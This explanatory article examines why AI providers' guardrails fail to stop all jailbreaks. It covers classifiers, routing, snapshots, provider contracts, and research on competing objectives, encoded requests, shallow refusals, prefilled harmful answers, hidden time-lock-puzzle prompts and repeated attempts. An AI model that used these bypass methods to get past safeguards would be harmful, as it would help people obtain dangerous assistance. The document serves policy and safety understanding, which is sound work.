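# Why AI providers' guardrails are not robust: jailbreaks found after release and unannounced changes

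## What are model-level guardrails, and what would make them robust?

A large language model is a computer program that responds to text by writing text, including computer code. A few companies train the most capable models and run them on their own machines. Everyone else uses these models through a chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, or through an API, a connection that lets other software send requests and receive answers. The company that serves a model to others is its provider. Usually the provider also developed the model, though cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft host models that other firms made. A person or organisation that builds a product on a provider's model, such as a clinic with an automated appointment assistant, is a deployer.

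Model-level guardrails are the safety measures that a provider builds into or around its model to stop harmful uses, such as getting help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. They don't include any checks that the clinic adds itself. Relying on the provider's guardrails is risky because people keep finding ways past them after a model's release, and because providers change them without changing the model's name.

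### One request through a served system

Suppose a programmer selects Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in June 2026, in the Claude app. The programmer attaches a file of code and asks whether an intruder could break in through the login page. Security specialists call such a question dual use because both defenders and attackers might ask it.

The app gives the model a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before anything the user typed. The provider writes these instructions for a chatbot, while a deployer using an API writes its own. Users do not normally see them in the conversation. Anthropic publishes its system prompts, but readers cannot confirm that the published text is the one in use. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of what AI companies disclose about changes after release, treats the system prompts of running services as something outsiders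 cannot inspect.

The request then goes to an input classifier. A safety classifier is a separate automated system, often a smaller AI model, that blocks requests or answers it scores as harmful. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including web search results and attached files, so the programmer's code could trigger a block even if the typed question would not. The provider alone decides what to block. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin", which means the company tunes the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. A harmless request that a guardrail blocks is a false positive. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and the programmer's question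 may well fall inside it. Anthropic classifies looking for flaws that other available models could also find as low-risk dual use, a category in which it expects to allow many requests but still block a large fraction.

If the request passes, the user usually notices nothing, though OpenAI's users may notice a pause. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, an extra check can delay an answer or stop it from appearing, and a notice of such a check does not by itself mean the user broke a rule.

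The model may still decline a request because its developer trained it to. Training sets the model's weights, the many numbers it uses to compute its answers, and a provider can fully revise this guardrail only by producing new weights. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that the models in ChatGPT were traditionally trained either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to intend. This works against openly malicious requests but is brittle when users disguise their intent. It also suits dual-use subjects badly, because a general answer about a virus may be safe where a detailed one is not. Yuan and colleagues, all at OpenAI, therefore focused training on the safety of the answer instead. Users will find a deliberately general answer harder to recognise as a guardrail than an outright refusal.

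An output classifier, also run by the provider, checks the text as the model writes it. In its developer documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic warns that a block can come before the first word or partway through, and tells developers to discard any partial text. OpenAI sometimes withholds the whole answer until the check is complete, so if the answer fails, the user sees no text. Anthropic's API returns the status "refusal" for both a classifier's block and the model's own refusal, and Anthropic directs developers to a second field to find out which classifier acted.

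Fallback means sending a blocked request to another, usually weaker, model. The Claude app does this by default, though users can turn it off. The app reruns the programmer's question on Claude Opus 4.8 (a blocked biology question goes to Claude Opus 5), shows a notice, labels the answer with the model's name, and stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. OpenAI has used a message that lets the user choose whether to retry on a faster model that may be less capable. Providers also route requests that no classifier has blocked. In October 2025, OpenAI described a router that picks out parts of ChatGPT conversations with signs of acute distress and sends them to particular models.

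Some guardrails act only after the provider detects a pattern across many requests. Anthropic said in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that it would keep all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. When an organisation's requests to GPT-5 repeatedly cross a high-risk threshold, OpenAI returns errors and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, it cuts off the organisation's access. A deployer can attach a code to each of its users so that OpenAI can block one user without blocking the others. Nobody outside the provider sees this monitoring until a warning or a block arrives.

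Providers decide how much users see of a guardrail. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it openly rerouted security and biology questions. For requests that might help someone build a competing frontier model, it weakened the answers without telling users, who could not distinguish this guardrail from a less capable model. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the company had disclosed the practice in a paragraph of the 319-page safety document published with the model and had estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Goldman also reported that, within about a day of protest from researchers, the company promised to make the safeguard visible.

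### Weights, system and surface

The served system is everything that produces the answer a user sees: weights, system prompt, classifiers, routing and serving software. Abraham and Bucknall sort changes to it into three layers. Changes at the model layer alter the weights, for example through further training or quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save computing. The system layer includes system prompts, classifiers, search and other tools, routing, and the amount of computation the provider allows for each answer. The surface layer includes differences between a provider's chatbot and its API, and switching from one model to another mid-session.

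Guardrails also vary with how a user accesses the model. If the programmer had sent the same question over the API, no Opus model would have answered it, because Anthropic leaves fallback off there until the developer configures it. OpenAI states in *Cybersecurity checks* that the safeguards in its API differ from those in Codex, its coding tool. Hosting companies introduce further differences. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure cloud applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API lacks.

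Fable 5 is the best example of how much the system layer matters. Anthropic released it together with Claude Mythos 5, which it offered only to a small group of security organisations and infrastructure companies. The two are the same underlying model but differ in their safeguards. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the strongest model in the world at cybersecurity, and reports that in its own tests the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive tasks.

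### Jailbreaks and the rate at which they succeed

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do what its guardrails are meant to prevent. To work on a system like Fable 5, it has to get past both the classifiers and the model's training, neither of which can stop every attempt. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific harmful behaviour, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a wide range of harmful requests. Anthropic adds a milder class, the minor jailbreak, which only gets through requests in the safety margin or ambiguous ones close to it. Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported up to 30 June 2026 as minor, but that classification depends on where the company itself had drawn the line between the safety margin and harmful requests.

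The meaning of "universal" also varies. Anthropic defined a universal jailbreak in its launch announcement as one that lets a user use the model as if it had no safeguards. Three weeks later, the company described one as unblocking an entire class of harmful behaviours. A technique that unblocked everything in cybersecurity but nothing in biology would fit the later description but arguably not the earlier one. A claim that testers found no universal jailbreak should therefore state which definition it uses.

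Researchers usually summarise an attack by its attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which it gets a harmful answer, as judged by a stated rule. Suppose they send a model 60 harmful requests, using the same jailbreak each time, and count every answer that isn't a refusal as harmful. If they count 18, the rate is 30%. A stricter judge who counts only answers with accurate, usable detail might find 9 among the same 60 answers and report 15%.

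The number of attempts also matters, since an attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt had a 15% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. A system that refused every request would have an attack success rate of 0% but be useless, so the false positive rate should be reported too. Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, a figure that includes both false positives and correct blocks.

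### Resistance and stability

A robust guardrail may mean one with resistance, which holds when someone tries to defeat it, or one with stability, which treats the same requests the same way next month as it does today. A guardrail can have either property without the other.

Suppose an invented provider, Northgate, leaves its model and classifiers unchanged for a year. Its guardrail is stable but weak, because a well-known jailbreak obtains harmful answers to 30% of test requests in both January and December. Neither attackers nor a clinic that built its assistant on Northgate's model have to deal with unexpected changes. A second invented provider, Southgate, retrains its classifiers every few weeks. Its guardrail is resistant, since no attack that anyone tries succeeds more than 2% of the time. But it is also unstable, and blocks 1% of the clinic's harmless questions about medicine doses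 in March, 12% in April and 3% in May.

In practice the two properties conflict, because closing a gap means changing the guardrail, and a change aimed at attackers can also affect legitimate users. In June 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that a new classifier that closed a reported bypass of Fable 5 also flagged more harmless coding requests. Freezing guardrails to avoid such side effects would not be worth leaving known gaps open, and deployers can adapt to changes if the provider announces and dates them.

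Drift is a change over time in how a deployed system answers the same requests. Models normally pick their words partly at random, so an unchanged system may refuse a borderline request on Monday and answer it on Tuesday. Detecting drift therefore requires comparing how often the system gives each kind of answer over many requests. Developers can reduce the randomness with certain settings, but Abraham and Bucknall point out that these settings do not guarantee that the same version of the model is still running.

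### What a model's name fixes

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model's weights, with its own identifier. An alias is a name the provider can point to a newer snapshot. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` identifies a snapshot and `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias. Anthropic told developers in 2025 that it typically moved aliases within a week of a new snapshot's release, and recommended using the snapshot's identifier in finished products. Some aliases move often. Abraham and Bucknall traced `deepseek-chat`, an alias of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

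A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is a fixed snapshot or an alias that can change. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, undated identifiers from the 4.6 generation onward are snapshots, so `claude-sonnet-4-6` stays fixed even though it looks like an older alias. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists `gpt-5.6` as an alias for `gpt-5.6-sol`. OpenAI also says that the model behind a cybersecurity alias can change and depends on the access it has approved for the customer, so two customers may send the same name on the same day and reach different models.

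Even a snapshot fixes only the weights. Anthropic promises that these stay constant for the life of an identifier, but says that the parts around them can change, including the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the software that picks each next word), occasionally with "minor differences in observable behavior". Some changes are larger. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced in August that the company had retrained one of those classifiers and that biology-related fallbacks had dropped by about 85% in its own testing. Fable 5 now answered many questions that had gone to an Opus model the week before, while the name in the model menu did not change.

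## What do providers promise about their guardrails?

Anthropic did not need its customers' agreement to retrain that biology classifier. In its contract with business customers, it does not promise to keep a classifier unchanged or to give notice before changing it, and OpenAI's contract gives OpenAI almost as much freedom. Providers describe their guardrails at length in launch announcements and in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. But their customer contracts contain very little about guardrails, and most of that puts duties on the customer.

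### What Anthropic claimed for Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it called the new safeguards "robust enough for a general release" and backed this with test results. An outside partner sent the model harmful requests about planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and evading defences, each in a single message. Fable 5 complied with none of them, whether or not the partner added one of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. A bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders for the flaws they find, produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. Anthropic also disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test.

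Results like these show how the guardrails handled attacks that testers tried before the launch, but they are not a promise about attacks that people invent later. Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that it is "likely impossible to completely prevent universal jailbreaks". Its stated goal was to make the remaining ones so slow and costly that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale.

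Anthropic restated this position twice that month. On 12 June, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, it wrote that it suspected perfect resistance was "not currently possible for any model provider". It added that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrower jailbreaks, and that people would probably find universal ones eventually. On 30 June, when it announced the model's return, Anthropic called it "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks.

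The launch statement is the strongest of these, although it sounds the narrowest. If nobody can rule out universal jailbreaks, nobody can rule out jailbreaks in general. The reverse does not follow, because a model could be open to many narrow jailbreaks and still have no universal one. The word "currently" in the 12 June version leaves room for a better technique later.

Anthropic offered no proof for any of the three. It compared models to ordinary software, which nobody expects to be free of vulnerabilities, but conceded in a footnote that engineers generally find and patch software flaws more easily than jailbreaks. By 12 June, the company had an obvious interest in persuading officials that no provider could meet a standard of perfection. The launch statement deserves more weight because Anthropic made it before the dispute, in an announcement meant to attract customers.

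Other developers had accepted much the same limits a year earlier, at least collectively. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes the practices of its members, which develop the most capable models. The Forum considers it an open question whether training a model to refuse can be made reliable. Developers therefore usually combine several safeguards and then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Forum also expects some safeguards to become less effective over time or to need updating. Because the Forum writes on behalf of its members as a group, the report does not show what any one of them would promise a customer.

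Anthropic also does not promise to block everything in a risky subject. It does not intend to stop all cybersecurity work on Fable 5, and it trains its classifiers to distinguish four categories of use, from the most clearly dangerous to the most clearly harmless. When it repaired a reported bypass in June, Anthropic repeated that it did not expect the safeguards to block all routine, low-risk defensive work. A customer who sees Fable 5 find a flaw in code may therefore be unable to tell whether a guardrail failed or allowed the request by design.

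### What the contracts cover

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the contract for businesses and developers, the company provides its services and the model's outputs "as is" and "as available", without a warranty of any kind. Anthropic specifically declines to promise that outputs will be accurate, complete or error-free, or that use will be uninterrupted. Because the disclaimer covers both services and outputs, it applies when a classifier misses a harmful request and when the model answers one.

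The launch announcement is not part of the contract either. The commercial terms contain an integration clause, which makes the terms and any documents they incorporate the parties' entire agreement about the service. These documents include Anthropic's usage policy and price list, but no launch announcement or system card. A clinic that chose Fable 5 because of the bug bounty result would therefore struggle to bring a contractual claim if someone broke the safeguards a week later. Other laws, such as those against deceptive advertising, might still apply to what a company tells the public, and Anthropic limits its disclaimers to what the law permits.

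OpenAI gives business customers one warranty that Anthropic does not. In the May 2025 version of its Services Agreement, it promises that its services will "conform in all material respects with the Documentation". If the documentation stated precisely that a classifier checks every answer about dangerous pathogens, a customer could argue that serving the model without that classifier broke the warranty. A help page that only warns that a check may delay or withhold an answer gives the customer much less to enforce. Apart from this warranty, OpenAI also provides its services "as is" and does not guarantee that they will meet a customer's requirements or that it will correct defects. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that archives companies' terms, found that OpenAI's business terms this year also do not guarantee that it will correct defects.

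OpenAI makes far firmer commitments about information security in the same agreement. It agrees to follow a stated set of security measures and, once a year, to give any customer who asks a copy of an independent auditor's report. If an update materially weakens the service's security features taken as a whole, the customer may leave. OpenAI's usual exclusion of indirect losses, such as lost profits, does not apply if it breaches this security undertaking. OpenAI makes these commitments even though perfect information security, like perfect guardrails, is unattainable. They cover administrative, technical and physical security, and OpenAI makes no comparable commitment about refusals or jailbreaks.

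Consumers get no stronger promises than businesses do. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) both offer the chatbots "as is", and Anthropic's terms specifically disclaim warranties of reliability and security. Loyal Agents, a project that compared AI companies' consumer terms in 2026, found that the terms for xAI's chatbot, Grok, allocate risk in a similar way. The project also points out that a company selling an AI agent built on someone else's model can accept duties to its customers that the model's provider has not accepted. The clinic, for example, could make promises to its patients without having a matching promise from the provider.

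### Who bears the cost of a failure

Where the contracts mention safety measures directly, they forbid people to bypass them. OpenAI's business customers must not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", or permit their own users to do so. Both companies' consumer terms contain a similar ban. Anyone who successfully jailbreaks a model therefore breaches their contract, but under most of these terms the provider whose guardrail failed does not.

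The deployer also has to check what the model produces. Anthropic requires business customers to evaluate whether outputs suit their purpose, with human review where appropriate, and to tell their users not to rely on factual claims without checking them. OpenAI makes the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs".

Suppose a stranger jailbreaks the clinic's appointment assistant and uses it to plan an attack on a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the model's provider. Under Anthropic's terms, the clinic would have to defend Anthropic and cover any judgment against it, because the claim relates to a user's violation of the usage policy. OpenAI's terms are broader, covering any third party's claim related to an application the customer has built. Both companies limit most liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, but the limit doesn't apply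 to this duty, so the clinic could owe far more than it ever paid for the model. Anthropic's terms excuse the customer from this duty to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, breach of contract or violation of law.

The protection that providers offer customers is much narrower. Anthropic will defend a customer against claims that the customer's paid use of the model infringes intellectual property, and OpenAI's main indemnity covers the same kind of claim. Neither offers to defend a customer against claims that the model gave someone dangerous help. If the failure damaged the clinic's own business, the clinic would first have to identify a promise that the provider had broken. Even then, it could ordinarily recover no more than a year's fees, and nothing for lost profits.

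A deployer can also lose access because of what its users do. Anthropic may suspend some or all of the service if it reasonably believes that any user is breaking its policies. It promises to make reasonable efforts to give notice but accepts no liability for the deployer's losses. OpenAI may ask the deployer to suspend the offending user, and steps in if the deployer does not act promptly. If a security emergency forces OpenAI to restrict the whole service, it promises to make reasonable efforts to keep the restriction narrow.

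### Notice of changes

Anthropic usually gives business customers 30 days' notice before changing its contract terms, although changes made in response to new law take effect immediately. The commercial terms set no notice period for changes to a model or its classifiers, so the clinic's developers might first learn of a stricter classifier when the assistant stops answering.

OpenAI comes closer to a promise. It may update its services periodically, but it will email the customer if an update materially reduces their functionality. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to end the contract on 30 days' written notice. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, an archive copy captured in August 2026, shows that OpenAI kept this provision in the version dated January 2026.

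OpenAI's clause fits guardrails poorly. It gives no threshold for when functionality has fallen "materially", so it is unclear whether it would cover the invented provider Southgate going from blocking 1% of the clinic's harmless medicine questions to blocking 12%. The customer's right to leave begins only when OpenAI sends the notice, so OpenAI judges first whether a change qualifies. An update that made a model easier to jailbreak might not trigger the clause, since the model would answer more requests. Five business days is also a short time to measure a change, find another provider and decide to move.

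| Contract | Changes to the service | Usual limit on the provider's liability |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, business | No notice period for changes to models or classifiers | Fees paid in the previous 12 months |
| OpenAI, business | Notice if an update materially reduces functionality | Payments in the previous 12 months |
| Anthropic, consumer | May modify the service at any time without notice | Payments in the previous 6 months or $100, whichever is greater |
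| OpenAI, consumer | May update the service, including for security or safety reasons | Payments in the previous 12 months or $100, whichever is greater |

Providers promise more about withdrawing a service than about altering it. OpenAI tells consumers that it will notify them before discontinuing a service and refund what they have prepaid. Anthropic says it will "strive" to give consumers reasonable notice if it stops offering a service, except in urgent situations such as preventing abuse.

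Customers who use a model through a cloud host also depend on that host. In its *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic disclaims responsibility for platforms such as Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, and warns that changes to them may materially affect a customer's use of Claude. Customers have even less protection when they use beta (trial) features. Anthropic limits its liability for these features to $1,000 or the past year's fees, whichever is less, and OpenAI reserves the right to change its beta services at any time without notice.

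### What a pinned snapshot fixes

A deployer that wants stability can pin a snapshot by requesting it by its own identifier instead of an alias. Anthropic promises that the weights behind an identifier will not change, which helps keep guardrails stable because the refusals a model learned in training are part of its weights. A deployer using the API can also hold its own system prompt constant, but the promise does not cover the provider's classifiers or routing. Choosing the same model from a chatbot's menu keeps even less constant, because the provider writes the system prompt there.

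When a snapshot's weights are fixed, a jailbreak that defeats the model's trained refusals will keep working for as long as the provider serves that snapshot, unless something outside the weights stops it. Anthropic was able to respond to the bypass reported in June by training a new classifier, and it returned Fable 5 to service under the same name less than three weeks after the suspension. If pinning had also kept the classifiers unchanged, Anthropic would have had to either leave the bypass open for every customer who had pinned the model or break its promise to them.

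The legal force of the promise is also uncertain. Anthropic makes it in its developer documentation, which the integration clause does not list by name. OpenAI's warranty covers conformity with documentation, so it might give a similar statement more force. That would depend on which pages the agreement counts as documentation and how precisely they describe what stays fixed.

A customer who wants more than the standard terms promise has to negotiate for it. Anthropic can update its commercial terms itself, but any other change requires a written document signed by both sides. A large hospital group might obtain a clause requiring notice of classifier changes, while a small clinic that accepts the standard terms online is in a much weaker position to ask for one.

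### Why providers do not promise more

If Anthropic is right that nobody can rule out jailbreaks, no company can honestly guarantee perfect resistance to them. Anthropic argued in June that requiring such resistance of every developer would essentially halt the release of new frontier models. For Fable 5, it aimed instead to leave attackers only narrow or very costly jailbreaks, and to detect and stop successful attacks quickly.

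Anthropic pursues this aim through "defense in depth", combining safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. One safeguard is to look for patterns of misuse across many requests, which requires keeping records. For models that Anthropic designates as "Covered Models", its contract allows it to retain and review customers' requests and the models' answers for safety, even where it had previously agreed to keep none.

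If training stopped 90% of harmful requests and a classifier independently stopped 90% of the rest, only 1% would get through. But attackers choose their requests deliberately, and if the same disguise fooled both layers, as many as 10% could get through, no better than with either layer alone. The Frontier Model Forum recognises the value of testing safeguards in combination as well as individually, since a combined test can reveal weaknesses that appear only when the safeguards work together.

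Anthropic aims to make universal jailbreaks "very expensive to produce", but it does not state how many hours of expert work or how much money would count as very expensive, or how fast its monitoring must catch an attack. If a small team found a universal jailbreak in a week, outsiders could not tell from these statements alone whether the safeguards had fallen short of their aim.

Providers could promise many things between a guarantee of perfection and no warranty at all, such as a deadline for responding to a serious jailbreak. Anthropic moved some way towards this on 30 June. For the most severe class of jailbreak, it undertook to begin deploying preliminary mitigations immediately after confirming the severity, and it offered to share new safeguards with the US government for independent testing. Both commitments concern how the company will respond, and it made them in an announcement,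 so business customers have no clear way to enforce them.

Providers also have a good reason to keep the right to change their guardrails. Anthropic describes tuning a classifier as slow, repetitive work, because each version has to catch harmful requests, let harmless ones through and withstand jailbreaks. Starting with a very broad biology classifier let the company release Fable 5 while that work continued. Announcing a repair in advance could also help attackers exploit the gap before it closes. That is a reason to keep quiet beforehand, but a much weaker reason not to publish a dated notice once the change is live.

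## Why can training and filters not stop every jailbreak?

Anthropic called full robustness "probably impossible" without offering proof. Researchers have been studying the question since 2023, some by running experiments to find where safety training fails and others by proving theorems about simplified models and filters. The experiments are the better guide to real products, although many used models that providers have since replaced. The theorems cover every guardrail of a certain kind, but they rest on assumptions that a deployed system may not meet.

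### Conflicting goals

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, a stage called pretraining. In later stages, they train it to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) argues that these goals can conflict, and calls this cause of jailbreaks competing objectives. Most requests don't trigger the conflict. But an attacker can add a harmless-looking instruction about the form of the answer that is hard to follow while refusing. The model then has to ignore the instruction or answer the request, and much of its training makes it more likely to answer.

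To test this, Wei and colleagues took 32 harmful requests from material that OpenAI and Anthropic had used in their own safety testing. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, answered 3% of them when the researchers asked directly. It answered 25% when they added an instruction restricting the wording of the answer, and none when they reversed that instruction, so the effect depended on what the instruction said. These rates count any answer on the subject, even one too inaccurate to be useful. The researchers had no access to GPT-4's training, so they could confirm their explanation only indirectly.

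Wei and colleagues expect the conflict to persist in larger models because it comes from the goals of training rather than a shortage of data. The method used to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, penalised the model during safety training for moving too far from its pretrained behaviour. They suggest that developers may have to build human values into pretraining instead of adding them afterwards.

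### Abilities that safety training missed

Their second cause is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more types of text than safety training does, so a model picks up abilities it hasn't been taught to use safely. For example, it may learn to read a simple text encoding without ever seeing an encoded request that it should refuse.

A more capable model can be easier to jailbreak because it understands requests that a weaker model can't. When Wei and colleagues encoded harmful requests, the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand them and gave harmful answers to only 3%. GPT-4 could read the encoding and gave harmful answers to 34%. Developers can add any encoding they know about to safety training, but that doesn't cover the new abilities that larger models acquire.

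Combinations of jailbreak techniques are even harder to cover. One combination of simple techniques got GPT-4 to give harmful answers to 94% of the requests, while most simple techniques used alone succeeded on less than 40%. Experiments in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) also support the idea that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed together, because safety training has not prepared it for the combination.

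Training a model to refuse one category of jailbreak can leave it open to others. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3, a 2023 model, to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play jailbreak in the study failed against it. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 techniques in the comparison worked.

Wei and colleagues concluded that guardrails need "safety-capability parity", meaning that they should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A classifier that can't decode a request can't detect whether it is harmful. It could block everything it can't decode, but that would also block programmers who use the same encoding for ordinary work. Anthropic describes its classifiers as AI systems smaller than the model, so they may still miss harmful requests that the model can understand.

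### Refusals that depend on the first few words

A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. They studied small versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, models whose weights Meta and Google had published. Both models began their answers to harmful requests with a stock refusal phrase about 96% of the time.

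Starting an answer with a stock refusal phrase can prevent most harmful answers, even in a model without safety training. Qi and colleagues tested the version of Llama 2 that had received no such training and found that it gave harmful answers to 68.6% of test requests. When they forced its answers to begin with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to as little as 2.1%, because text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one.

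The reason is easier to see if the probability of a harmful answer is written as a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful first token) × P(the rest, given that first token)

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of starting a harmful answer and a 90% chance of continuing once it has started. The overall chance of a harmful answer is 45%. If training reduces the first chance to 0.1% and leaves the second at 90%, the overall chance falls to 0.09%, and the model looks safe in ordinary tests. But if anything gets it past the first token, it still has a 90% chance of continuing.

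Training tends to produce this pattern because it includes almost no examples of a model starting a harmful answer and then refusing to finish it. People who write example answers for training do not write answers like this. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards or penalises answers that the model itself produces. A model that has learned to refuse at once rarely starts a harmful answer, so it is rarely penalised for continuing one.

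Qi and colleagues then trained Llama 2 on 256 examples in which an answer began harmfully and turned into a refusal. Attacks succeeded much less often afterwards:

| Type of attack on Llama 2 | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Answer already begun with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Answer already begun with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computer-optimised text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
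| Repeated sampling with varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model lost little general ability, but none of the attack rates reached zero. Later work has extended the repair. At positions 20 to 100 of an answer, models trained with the method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as models trained with a standard method. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), a model's internal state differs more clearly between harmful and harmless answers as the answer gets longer, and developers can detect this difference by inserting a marker that normally opens the model's turn.

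Shallow refusal therefore looks like a fault of particular training methods rather than a permanent limit, and developers can reduce it. It also matters less when the provider runs the model itself, as with Fable 5, because an output classifier checks the later parts of an answer too, and the provider can stop users from choosing how an answer begins.

### Behaviour that training makes rare

Better training might reduce each of these weaknesses without completely removing harmful behaviour. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) that, under certain assumptions, a jailbreak exists if the model retains any tendency to behave harmfully, however small.

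They treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved component, P₋, and a well-behaved one, P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad component before any prompt, and safety training reduces α. A prompt shifts weight towards the component more likely to have written it, and the model continues the text in that component's manner. Each sentence typical of the bad component multiplies the odds of that component by roughly e^β, where β measures how different the two components are.

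Every sentence also has a score for the behaviour in question, from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good. The theorem guarantees a prompt that brings the model's expected score within ε of the bad component's level, or below it. The number of sentences this takes is at most about:

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

Suppose α is one in a million, β is 5 and ε is 0.1. The formula gives 3.5, so four sentences would be enough for the attacker. If further training made the bad behaviour a million times rarer, reducing α to one in a trillion, the formula would give 6.3, so seven sentences would be enough, only three more than before.

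Two common precautions help only a little in this framework. A protective system prompt makes the required attack prompt longer, roughly in proportion to the system prompt's length. Generating 100 answers and showing the user only the best-behaved one would add less than one sentence to the attack prompt in the example.

The proof requires α to be above zero and the two components to remain distinguishable however long the text becomes. The bad component must also behave badly after every possible prompt. Nobody can extract such components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used specially trained copies of Llama 2 as stand-ins. They tested traits such as agreeableness, and the model's behaviour changed after about as many sentences as the theory predicted.

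The theorem does not show that every deployed system will help build a weapon. It concerns the behaviour of the next sentence, and a model with no dangerous knowledge can still produce a hostile one. It also leaves out classifiers, which might block the prompt before it reaches the model. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limits on prompt length could serve as a guardrail, because it takes a longer prompt to make a better-aligned model misbehave.

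### Filters with less computing power than the model

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) studied the filters that Wolf and colleagues left out. Their main theorem uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. In one such puzzle, the solver repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by the product of two large primes. Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra computers don't speed it up. The puzzle's creator knows the primes and can use them to take a shortcut.

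A prompt can read like ordinary text while its word choices encode a puzzle that hides an instruction. A model with enough computing time can solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but a much faster filter can't solve it and so can't tell the prompt from a harmless one. Ball and colleagues proved that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts that defeat every such filter in this way.

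The result assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure, as cryptographers generally believe. It also assumes that the filter runs significantly faster than the model and has no access to the model's weights while filtering. The most demanding assumption is that the model looks for hidden puzzles in its prompts and carries out what it finds. Ball and colleagues concede that this behaviour may be "contrived", but reply that artificial-looking weaknesses have turned into real ones before. They cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million, in which the thief used an apparently far-fetched flaw in programs on the Ethereum network.

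Ball and colleagues also proved a theorem about output filters, which holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. For this proof, they constructed both the model and the standard of harm, and neither the model nor the filter can consult that standard. They acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Their theorem matters more for harm that is hard to see, such as a business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain groups of clients.

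They conclude from these results that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. The proofs do not establish this for deployed systems. They show that some model defeats every fast filter, but not that Fable 5 does. Fable 5's provider also has the weights, trains the model to refuse, and could build a filter that reads the model's internal state.

The difficulty behind the theorem is real, though. A filter that uses much less compute than the model can let through requests that only the model understands. A provider can narrow the gap between them by giving the filter more compute, but if the filter became as capable as the model, the provider would need some way to make the filter itself safe.

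*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of mathematical proof, to argue that no robust set of guardrails can enforce a policy on what an AI system may answer. Even if the extension is sound, it shows only that some gap must exist, not how many gaps there are or how long an attacker would need to find one.

### Repeated attempts

Randomness also helps attackers, who can send a refused request again. The earlier example of ten attempts follows a general formula. If each of n independent tries succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is:

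1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each jailbreak attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 3,000 attempts, it is about 95%.

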